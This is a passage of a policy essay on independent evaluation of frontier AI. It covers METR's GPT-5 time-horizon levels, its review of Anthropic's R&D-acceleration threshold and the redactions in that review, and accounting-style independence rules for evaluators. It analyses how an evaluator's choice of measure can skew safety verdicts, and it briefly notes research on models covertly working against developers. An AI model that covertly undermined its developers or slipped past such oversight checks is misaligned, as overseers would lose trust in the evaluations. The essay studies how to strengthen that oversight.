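METR wrote the levels, chose the measure and applied the levels to the results. Outsiders can check part of this work, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and the raw data, which they can use to fit a different curve. They cannot check OpenAI's answers to the checklist in the same way, and they can only argue with the choice of 40 hours.

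### Why longer tasks are harder to score

Models kept improving after GPT-5. METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Extrapolating at that pace from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes gives about 31 hours after 15 months, not far short of the 40 hours METR had named. METR has added longer and more open-ended tasks since 2025, so new results may not be comparable to its old levels.

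*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's updated results in November 2026, and its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One difficulty is measuring how long the tasks take people. Timing an expert on a one-hour task costs little, but timing enough experts on tasks that take a week or more is expensive. According to Newsroom America, METR *estimated* that the longest new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones. Any error in those estimates would also make the model's horizon wrong.

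The other difficulty is scoring. A computer can check whether a program runs, but much of AI research is deciding what to try next, and a bad decision may take months to show. METR has added some tasks that require this kind of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

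These results suggest that models are weaker at judgement than at coding. They also depend more on the evaluator. When METR's staff decide whether a proposed evaluation is useful, their opinion is the score, and other researchers might have rated the proposals higher. The time horizon was attractive partly because a task's length and a program's success depend little on who measures them.

### Anthropic's factor of two

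In its work on Anthropic's Risk Reports, by contrast, METR started with the developer's threshold and argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report. In that section, Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

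METR agreed with that conclusion but rejected Anthropic's case for it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests, persuaded it. METR also complained that Anthropic had considered only full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before then.

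The threshold that Anthropic was using by August 2026 is about exactly that kind of speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in the company's July policy as two conditions, both of which have to hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
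- This is plausibly the result of AI automating the research, and not of faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic calls this "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and METR calls it the company's early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the review and was writing in a personal capacity.

Anthropic wrote two versions of the August report, a public one and a private one that METR was allowed to read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), compares their wording. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. It also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

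METR also calculated the acceleration implied by the private report's figures for one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

1.97 is less than two, but only by 1.5%, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that finely. An investor who read "not yet by a factor of 2" might picture a company at 1.3 or 1.5. The two versions of the report do not contradict each other, since an estimate can be just under two and still have a good chance of being too low, but they would give readers quite different impressions of the same evidence. ICAEW's test for a loose accounting rule is whether two materially different accounts could both count as properly prepared, and the two versions of this report present a very similar problem.

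In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". In a passage quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

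The two halves are consistent because the threshold concerns how fast capabilities are improving, and a catastrophe would require more than speed. It might require, for instance, a model that could do the important parts of the research without people, and that people then failed to control. METR's staff understood in October that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. If that was true in October, it was very probably true of the weaker models of July. The threshold is also meant to give early warning, so it should be reached before the risk is high. Given METR's verdict, the low risk can't be used as evidence that Anthropic was still below the threshold.

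### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published the review alongside a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw scores for Anthropic's unreleased models but did not ask to try those models themselves.

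Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though some members disagreed. The team as a whole would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3 times the earlier rate.

The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

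The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. METR also had to decide which models to include and what distribution of task difficulty to assume. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and as Brinsa notes, METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the estimate rose from about 1.7 because recent internal models were added, which nobody outside the company could have done.

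When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. This matters for the threshold because, if the older scores were too low, some of the apparent doubling never happened.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, a figure it presented as a guess. Anthropic's staff had not reached a consensus on the matter.

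Much larger numbers were also in circulation, and they measured other things.

| What someone estimated | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index, against its earlier rate | METR | 1.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | METR | 1.4 times |
| Improvement on well-specified tasks, against March 2024 to October 2025 | Most of METR's team | About 2 times |
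| How much faster staff felt they worked with the best internal model | Informal polls at Anthropic | About 12 times |

A researcher can work 12 times faster without the company's models improving 12 times faster, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model, Cotra assumes that progress in algorithms is proportional to √(*L* × *C*), where *L* is labour and *C* is computing power for experiments. If *C* does not change, four times the labour only doubles the progress. Because training compute was not growing any faster, Cotra reckons that algorithms had to improve two to three times faster for overall capabilities to improve twice as fast. Squaring that gives four to nine times the labour, which she raises to perhaps ten because good ideas get harder to find.

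In July, Kwa (2026), one of the METR researchers behind the time horizon, argued that coding agents alone were making Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa based this on Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumed that the new code was as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the conclusion. But even if Kwa was right, the same model implies that doubling the labour would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4, which is well short of a factor of two in capabilities.

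### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research.

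Despite the redactions, readers can follow the weaker part of METR's case, which is the argument from the benchmark index, including the choices that would lower the estimate to 1.1. They have to take the stronger part on trust, because the redactions hide the argument for the 80% and METR's reasons for seeing no bottleneck that would hold Anthropic back. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it even harder for readers to guess what it would show.

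Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This is some corroboration, since he has seen the data and his company did not fare especially well in the review, but it is not independent, because he works for the developer that METR reviewed.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped that check about halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

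In this case, Anthropic wrote the threshold, applied it first, and built the index and indicators that supplied most of the numbers. METR chose how to analyse the numbers and reached its own view, but hardly anyone else could repeat the work.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about wording

METR, its staff and Anthropic disagreed partly about facts. Nobody knew exactly how fast Anthropic's models were improving, how much of the improvement was due to AI, or whether gains on tasks that a computer can score extended to messier work. Better data would reduce all three uncertainties, and someone who saw the redacted material might already be able to reduce them a little.

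Even with perfect data, people could also disagree about what the threshold means, including which pace of research to use as the baseline. According to Benzinga's account of the public report, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. In Cotra's summary of the policy, the baseline is instead the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR's assessment used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic. If the company had once sustained a pace 20% above the average for that period, an acceleration of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6. If AI was already helping in 2025, and the pace without it would have been 10% lower, 1.9 would grow to 2.1.

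Another question is how much of the doubling AI has to cause. Suppose progress has exactly doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old rate. A reader who thinks AI alone must double the pace would put Anthropic below the threshold. By Cotra's summary, Anthropic has crossed it, since the total has doubled and AI is plausibly the reason.

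"Overall capabilities" is just as open to interpretation. METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks, and it warned that progress on vaguer work might be slower. One evaluator could accept the benchmark index as a fair proxy for overall capabilities, while another could require evidence about vaguer work before declaring the threshold crossed. In METR's November results, models failed to design one useful evaluation, which is a reasonable argument for requiring that evidence.

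Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold also depends on how sure anyone has to be. Anthropic privately thought it plausible that it had passed a factor of two, and METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold, so they hardly differed on whether a crossing was possible. If a plausible crossing is enough to trigger an early warning, Anthropic's private statement already met that standard. If a crossing has to be more likely than not, a central estimate just below two didn't meet it. The first condition complicates this, because it can apply when Anthropic only *expects* progress to be twice as fast. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, reading METR's assessment that same week, thought that it already had.

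METR's complaint about the 1.97 figure also raises a question of meaning. METR took the figures from Anthropic's own report, and its result was close to Anthropic's central estimate. The dispute was over whether a company that close to its own threshold should tell the public that it hasn't reached that threshold. Anthropic could settle most of these questions of meaning by adding a few sentences to its policy, but METR can only recommend that it do so.

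## Does threats-and-safeguards reasoning work when the evaluator sets the criteria?

The accountants' ethics code requires auditors to look for circumstances that might bias their judgement, such as a large fee or an old friendship. People need some idea of an unbiased judgement to recognise a biased one, and auditors get that idea from the accounting framework. METR had no equivalent framework when it evaluated GPT-5, so it wrote its own levels of concern.

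When evaluators choose the criteria, threats-and-safeguards reasoning is still a good way to find what might bias them, but it is much worse at showing that a safeguard has worked. It also does not protect against a bad test used by an unbiased evaluator.

Descriptions of the auditing model tend not to address evaluators that set their own criteria. *AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why*, an opinion piece in the trade publication Accounting Today, lists three conditions for independent verification. The auditor must be independent of the entity it examines, have unrestricted access to its records, and apply a standard set by an authority outside that entity. The piece objects to developers certifying themselves. An evaluator that writes its own criteria could argue that it meets all three conditions, since it too is outside the developer. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*,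 defines auditing as checking an entity's behaviour against "predefined" standards, regulations or norms. This definition rules out writing the standard afterwards, but it doesn't rule out the auditor writing it beforehand.

### A measure and a threshold

A pass-or-fail verdict follows a rule of this form:

fail if *m*(*x*) ≥ *t*

Here *x* is the system, *m* is the measure and *t* is the threshold. In METR's evaluation, *x* was GPT-5-Thinking, one of the measures was the 50% time horizon, and *t* was 40 hours. The score, *m*(*x*), was far below the threshold.

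Even if a regulator had fixed both *m* and *t*, a lenient evaluator could help a developer by misreporting the score, for instance by leaving out the model's best runs. But a second evaluator could run the same measure on the same system, get a higher score and ask the first to explain the gap.

If the evaluator chooses the measure *m* and the threshold *t*, its work is much harder to check. A second evaluator who repeats the work with the same choices will get the same verdict, which shows only that the first reported its numbers honestly. If the second evaluator prefers another measure and gets a different verdict, that shows only that the choice mattered. It doesn't show that the first evaluator's choice was slanted, because a slanted choice can look exactly like a reasonable judgement.

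This also weakens the ethics code's test of what a "reasonable and informed third party" would conclude. That third party would have reason to suspect a valuer who departs from the accepted method for warehouses, but would see no such departure when an evaluator uses one of five defensible methods.

The evaluator's choice of criteria doesn't always affect the verdict, and it didn't for GPT-5. It matters when the score is close to the threshold or when reasonable measures give different results, as they did for Anthropic's factor of two.

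One of these choices, easily overlooked, is what to assume when evidence is missing. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck asks whether an assessor should mark down a developer that refuses access or make a best guess. Guessing rewards developers who hide bad results, while marking them down produces scores that outsiders can't read as the assessor's best estimate. AI Lab Watch, which rates developers on safety, initially gave Google a poor security rating because the company disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the ratings less credible. Either policy is defensible, but the same developer could pass if the assessor guesses and fail if the assessor marks it down for refusing access.

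### How much room the choice leaves

A toy example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. An evaluator has five defensible measures, each with its own threshold. A model has a 30% chance of passing on each, and the results are independent. If the evaluator picks one measure at random, the model has a 30% chance of passing. If the evaluator runs all five and reports whichever suits the developer, the chance that at least one is a pass is

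1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

so the model's chance of a favourable report rises from 30% to 83%, although every measure is defensible and every reported number is true.

Real measures are rarely independent, because a model that is good at one hacking test is usually good at others. This correlation leaves the evaluator less room for choice. Suppose all five measures give the same result with probability *r* and are otherwise independent, as before. The correlation between any two measures is then *r*, and the chance of at least one pass is 0.3*r* + 0.83(1 − *r*).

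An evaluator inclined towards alarm can instead look for a measure that gives a fail. With five independent measures, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%, compared with 70% for a measure picked at random.

| Correlation between measures | Chance of finding a pass | Chance of finding a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 76% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% |

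The alarmed evaluator has the easier task only because each measure is more likely to produce a fail than a pass. If the five measures are independent, there is an 83% chance that the results include both a pass and a fail, so two evaluators with opposite leanings could each publish the verdict they wanted. Actual tests fall between full independence and full correlation, as GPT-6 Astra's uneven results on Irregular's suites suggest.

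An honest evaluator can also skew the results. IESBA lists confirmation bias and selective perception, in which people's expectations influence what they see, among the biases that can distort an accountant's judgement. An evaluator who expects a model to be safe may accept the first passing result but recheck a failing one to find out what went wrong. Rechecking only the failing results, if done enough, has much the same effect as picking from five.

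One remedy is to make the evaluator choose before seeing any results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators record a plan before testing begins, justify any later changes, and report planned tests separately from exploratory ones. In the toy example, choosing in advance brings the chance of a pass back down to 30%.

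Choosing the measure in advance works less well if the evaluator can guess the results. Suppose five measures have pass rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. An evaluator who picks one at random gives the model a 30% chance of passing, but one who knows the rates can write the most lenient measure into the plan and give it a 50% chance. Evaluators who have tested a developer's earlier models often have a good idea of which tests its next model is likely to fail.

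Reporting every result would also help, because readers could see that a single pass came with four fails. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, says that disclosing scope and method is critical, especially where the lack of agreed standards forces auditors to weigh many factors. But disclosure can't cover the measures an evaluator decided not to run.

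### What each threat becomes

All five of the ethics code's threats can affect the choice of criteria as well as the way an evaluator applies them.

An auditor's self-interest usually concerns a particular client, and the auditor can remove it by selling that client's shares. An evaluator that owns a benchmark has an interest in the benchmark itself. For example, an evaluator that charges developers to run its hacking test may have to choose the measure for a new round of evaluations. If it chooses its own test, it collects fees from every developer, including those that fail. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid paying evaluators more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. They would also let companies that sell testing infrastructure advise on what to commission, but not vote on who gets the work. The payment rule removes a reason to slant the verdict, but an evaluator would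 still be tempted to choose a measure it owns, or to keep using it after models have become too capable for it. Giving the benchmark away would end the fees, but the evaluator would still gain prestige if others adopted it.

This kind of interest is hard to avoid, because people who know enough to say what evaluators should test have often built some of the tests. Kalkar and colleagues recommend giving priority to methods that test AI in the settings where people use it. Two of them disclose that they organise FRAME, a project that provides such methods and shared infrastructure for applying them. That doesn't make the recommendation wrong.

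In a self-review, an auditor has to assess their own earlier judgement about the client, such as a valuation. An evaluator who built the test must also judge whether the test was any good. IESBA's closest example of self-review in assurance work is a firm that designs a client's IT system and then gives assurance on information the system produces. But that example is for attestation engagements, in which someone else is responsible for the information. In a direct engagement, the practitioner always produces the information, so self-review is part of the job. The general definition in IESBA's Code still applies to a benchmark that the evaluator designed last year and relies on today. An outside reviewer can help, but has no agreed standard for judging whether the benchmark is good enough. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that evaluators cannot credibly certify their own methods and that separate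 institutions should validate them.

Advocacy normally means that an accountant promotes a client's position, but an evaluator may have a position of its own. If a group has campaigned for a law restricting any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a high score for a model near that threshold would support its campaign, so it has a reason to choose a measure that produces high scores. A group that has argued against regulation has a reason to choose one that produces low scores. IESBA's definition also mentions promoting an "employing organization's" position, so it could be read to cover these cases, but the usual remedies fit them poorly. Evaluators can disclose and sell shares, but they have no comparable way to get rid of their convictions. Kalkar and colleagues ask only that evaluators' views not determine their findings in advance, and they concede that political and ideological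 conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones.

People accuse evaluators of bias in both directions. In the essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI complains that evaluators avoid talking about human extinction, and reports that a search for "extinction" on AISI's website found nothing. One commenter suggested that sharing information selectively could be more cooperative if it made people take AI risk more seriously, but added that this was not a solid basis for decisions. Mökander describes a similar split in older kinds of auditing, where activist researchers run adversarial audits to expose injustice, while professional firms aim to reassure. Either aim could affect which of five defensible measures an evaluator thinks is best.

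A familiarity threat usually arises when people have worked together for too long. IESBA also recognises that an accountant can become too familiar with the subject matter, which may be the bigger problem in AI evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues, drawing on work by the Center for Democracy & Technology, warn that evaluators and developers' staff share social networks and ideas about AI risk, which could create an intellectual "monoculture". The ControlAI adviser makes a similar complaint, noting that senior people at METR and AISI used to work for developers. A commenter replied that financial regulators also hire from the industry they oversee, because expertise is scarce, and that critics should point to particular bad decisions instead.

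Auditors deal with familiarity by rotating staff, but a replacement who trained in the same places may choose the same measure for the same reasons. Shared assumptions also make the toy example misleadingly reassuring. Measures that all reflect the same idea of danger will be highly correlated, so an evaluator has little room to get a preferred verdict by choosing among them. But if that idea is wrong, all five measures will miss the same thing, and their agreement will look like strong evidence.

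Developers may intimidate an evaluator without making any threats. An evaluator that depends on developers for access to unreleased models may avoid a measure likely to embarrass one of them, in order to keep that access. According to the ControlAI adviser, insiders said that they could not criticise developers publicly without losing access, though this evidence is anonymous and second-hand. The pressure also varies between groups. Buck says that Redwood Research, a safety research group, does not depend much on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would not threaten its existence.

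Published criteria protect auditors from this kind of pressure. A finance director who dislikes an accounting treatment can threaten to hire another firm, but the auditor can reply that IFRS requires the treatment and that the next firm will have to say the same. An evaluator that set its own threshold can't give that reply, because the developer can ask it to choose a different threshold. The developer may even have a reasonable argument for the change, so the evaluator can give way without feeling it has done anything wrong.

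### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Choosing a threshold involves two different judgements. One is the chance *p*(*s*) of a disaster if a developer releases a model that scores *s*, and the other is the highest acceptable chance, *a*. If *p*(*s*) rises with *s*, the threshold *t* is the score at which *p*(*s*) reaches *a*.

Suppose experts agree that releasing a model with a 20-hour time horizon carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, and one with a 40-hour horizon a 1 in 1,000 chance. (These numbers are also invented.) Someone willing to accept 1 in 1,000 would set the threshold at 40 hours, and someone willing to accept only 1 in 10,000 would set it at 20, even though they agree on all the facts. Evaluators can use their expertise to estimate *p*, but it doesn't determine what *a* should be.

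One view is that *a* is up to the developer's management. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body whose members are developers, describes risk assessment as the work of companies' internal teams, which outside assessments can complement and support. On this view, an evaluator that set the acceptable level of risk for a developer would be setting the developer's policy, a management responsibility that the ethics code prohibits regardless of safeguards. METR probably didn't take on that responsibility when it set levels for GPT-5, because the levels described what would concern METR, and OpenAI remained free to ignore them. It might have done so if OpenAI had promised to halt a release at whatever level METR chose.

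The other view is that *a* is a public decision, since most of the people a disaster would harm have no say in the company. Fortune (2026) published a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress that would have outside experts evaluate whether companies keep catastrophic risks "within acceptable bounds". If neither Congress nor a regulator defines those bounds, the outside experts will end up defining them one case at a time.

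Kalkar and colleagues want to prevent this. In their scheme, lawmakers decide which risks call for evaluation, standards bodies decide what evaluators should test against, and regulators or courts decide what should follow from the findings, which are "evidence, not verdicts". Kalkar and colleagues also describe a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress, under which the government would act only on an imminent risk that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An evaluator can't use skill at testing models to determine whether the first threshold should be 5, 50 or 500 deaths.

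The rule also contains a value judgement. "Fail if *m*(*x*) ≥ *t*" lets a model through unless someone shows it is dangerous. The ControlAI adviser objects that this puts the burden of proof on the public, and that developers should have to prove their work won't kill everyone. A commenter replies that the law normally leaves companies free until legislators decide otherwise, as it once did with medicines in the United States. They disagree about what society should do when the evidence is inconclusive, and an evaluator who adopts either rule takes a position on that question.

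Whichever view is right, someone other than the evaluator should make the decision on *a*. Threats-and-safeguards reasoning is a way to check whether a judgement is biased, so apart from the bar on management responsibilities, it barely addresses who should decide. Even an evaluator with no financial, personal or political stake would have no particular right to decide how much danger other people should accept.

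### Honest evaluators with bad tests

Independence also doesn't prevent honest error. If a baker's scales read 10% too heavy, two disinterested inspectors who use them will both get the wrong weight. Their agreement shows that neither is cheating, but the flour still weighs less than they think.

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that static benchmarks, developers' internal demonstrations and short-term tests reveal little about how AI systems perform in the real world. If that is right, an AI evaluator could easily satisfy every independence rule and still produce scores that have little to do with the danger being assessed.

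Kalkar and colleagues also point out that applying a method properly doesn't show that the method can support the conclusion. They give examples of fields that check the method separately. The US Food and Drug Administration expects drug companies to provide data showing that their laboratory procedures suit their purpose. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on computer models of reactor accidents includes comparing the models' predictions with experiments. In forensic science, researchers have reviewed the evidence behind whole techniques, including what each can and cannot establish.

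Bias and invalid measurement should produce different patterns of error. A biased evaluator's mistakes will tend to favour its own interests, for example by rating developers more leniently if they grant it access. An invalid test's mistakes should be unrelated to those interests and affect all developers. A researcher could tell the two apart with hundreds of evaluations and a record of what happened afterwards. No such record exists for catastrophic risks, and nobody wants the catastrophes needed to create one.

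As a partial substitute, Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from forensic laboratories and slipping simulated cases into evaluators' routine work without telling them. If the organisers know the right answer, they can see how often evaluators miss it. This would work better for some dangers than others, because an organiser could fairly easily plant a known flaw in a model's safeguards but not a known ability to cause a pandemic.

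The two problems also make each other worse. When nobody knows which tests are valid, many choices look defensible, so a biased evaluator has more to choose from. If research ruled out three of the five measures in the toy example, the chance of finding at least one pass would fall from 83% to 51%. Work on validity would therefore also reduce bias, although making evaluators more independent would not make a bad test valid.

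### Can the ethics code stretch this far?

Accountants have good answers to some of this. The Code consists of principles as well as specific rules. IESBA says that it is impossible to define every situation that creates a threat, and that accountants should not assume something is allowed just because the Code does not specifically prohibit it. The Code also explicitly covers direct engagements. Even without a standard like IFRS, an evaluator could ask what might bias its choice of measure and write down the answer.

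In some direct engagements, accountants write the criteria themselves. *ASAE 3500* (2024) is the Australian auditing standards board's standard for direct engagements on how well an organisation has carried out an activity. Its guidance describes engagements in which the practitioner "identifies or develops" the criteria. For example, an auditor asked whether a hospital programme is efficient may have to work out what counts as efficient. An assessor can therefore set the criteria and still be doing assurance work.

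But in the engagements the guidance describes, a legislative mandate lets the auditor decide what to examine and report on. AI evaluators mostly work by invitation, under terms that the developer negotiates. The criteria must still be suitable. ICAEW says that judgements based on an individual's experiences are not suitable criteria, so an expert's feeling that a model is dangerous would not be enough. The duties to identify threats and explain how the evaluator dealt with them still apply to AI evaluation, but an ethics code cannot give evaluators the authority to choose what to examine and report on, which auditors get from the legislature.

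Another answer is that financial audits need far more judgement than the formula *m*(*x*) ≥ *t* suggests. Under IFRS, fair value is the price a company would get for an asset in an orderly sale. A stake in an unlisted start-up may have no market price, and two competent valuers could value it very differently. Auditors also have to consider whether a company is a "going concern", able to stay in business for the foreseeable future, usually at least a year. Managers must disclose any material uncertainty that casts "significant doubt" on this. The standards give no percentage for "significant doubt", so the term is about as imprecise as "many" systems in OpenAI's threshold.

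Accountants don't have a fixed *m* and *t* for everything, so the contrast with AI evaluation is partly one of degree. Still, an auditor who thinks a start-up is worth less than its managers claim is estimating the same quantity as they are, a sale price, and cannot replace it with a more convenient one. Managers make the estimate first and have to disclose their main assumptions. Asset sales and bankruptcies also test such estimates fairly often, so an audit firm that is always too generous will build up an embarrassing record. Threats-and-safeguards reasoning can therefore work even when auditors use a good deal of judgement, as long as someone else has decided what they are judging and events sometimes show who was right.

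The best argument for keeping the method is that independence matters more when criteria are loose. In the toy example, the model has a 30% chance of passing if a neutral evaluator picks the measure at random, and an 83% chance if the evaluator wants to please the developer. If a regulator had fixed a single measure, both evaluators would get the same result unless the lenient one misreported it, and a second evaluator could catch that. With loose criteria, readers have little to rely on except the evaluator's independence.

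That argument justifies strict rules on money, access and jobs, and it favours removing a conflict over managing it. If an evaluator has no stake in a benchmark, nobody has to estimate how far the stake affected its choice. Safeguards are less convincing, because deciding that one has reduced a threat to an acceptable level requires judging how different the choice might have been without the threat, and with five defensible measures there is very little to base that on. Independence also doesn't make verdicts consistent. If many neutral evaluators each picked one of the five measures at random, on average about 30% would pass the model and 70% would fail it.

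The Code's last resort is to decline the work. When one audit firm declines, another with fewer ties to the client can replace it. But if the problem is that evaluators have to choose criteria at all, every evaluator has it. If they all declined, only the developer's own assessment would be left.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should be able to define metrics and criteria "rather than simply validating companies' preselected approaches". It combines this with disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors, and terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the answer. But the argument is sound, since a developer has a larger stake in the verdict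 than almost any evaluator. It is most persuasive for *m*, where evaluators know about things that developers may prefer not to measure, and much less persuasive for the part of *t* that depends on how much risk other people should bear.

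## What do today's independence rules for AI evaluators cover?

Readers who cannot check a verdict against accepted criteria must rely heavily on the evaluator's independence. Evaluators published a standard for independence in December 2025, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced terms for outside teams that would work closely with their staff. Most of these rules protect evaluators from pressure and temptation, while few concern the choice of test and none sets a threshold.

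### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve organisations that want to make independent evaluation more rigorous and credible. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs it. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the Forum published its standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025. The standard sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations and comes with a checklist.

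The standard requires that the developer not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This wording comes from *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), a critical reading of the standard by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman. Evaluators must also publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts that bear on the evaluation, such as a competitor of the developer owning shares in the evaluator. The checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

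Apart from the ban on control, these rules rely mostly on disclosure. An evaluator who finds a serious threat to its independence must tell readers, whereas an accountant who cannot deal with such a threat must turn down the work. Whether the evaluator must do more depends largely on the conflict policy it wrote for itself.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, is fairly demanding. It bars anyone from evaluating a developer's systems while working for that developer or holding a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependant. Transluce holds no equity in developers and refuses funding that would give a funder editorial control or put any area of research off limits. It may charge developers for evaluations if both sides disclose the payment, but it had not yet charged any. It may also accept free computing credits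 if it discloses them.

METR's policy includes a test much like the accountants' "reasonable and informed third party" test. Staff write down the full details of a possible conflict, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, quotes this test approvingly and doubts that the Forum's members would pass it. METR applies the test to itself, as accountants do, but no regulator can later make it defend its answer.

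### Conditions for working inside a developer

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier companies called for embedded evaluators, outside people who work within a developer and have access to its internal systems, staff and documents. The Forum responded on 18 September with an open letter, and more than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

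- Evaluators are meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. Frontier companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and do not make any reward depend on the findings.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety, and the redaction process has a time limit.
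- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings or for "choosing reasonable evaluation methods". Evaluators can be confident that their funding will survive such findings.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

The letter is stricter than AEF-1 on ownership. AEF-1's rule on control covers only the developer under evaluation, while the letter rules out ownership or governance by any frontier company, so under the letter an evaluator owned by Anthropic could not be embedded at OpenAI.

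The fourth condition is unusual because it covers the choice of measure. A ban on retaliation would give evaluators less reason to avoid a test that might embarrass the developer. The condition does not specify which methods are reasonable or who would decide.

Developers don't have to accept these conditions. The signatories want someone to standardise, codify and enforce them, and they see embedded evaluation as a complement to wider public transparency. An evaluator could also satisfy every rule on independence and still have no effect. Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources or if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.

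### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

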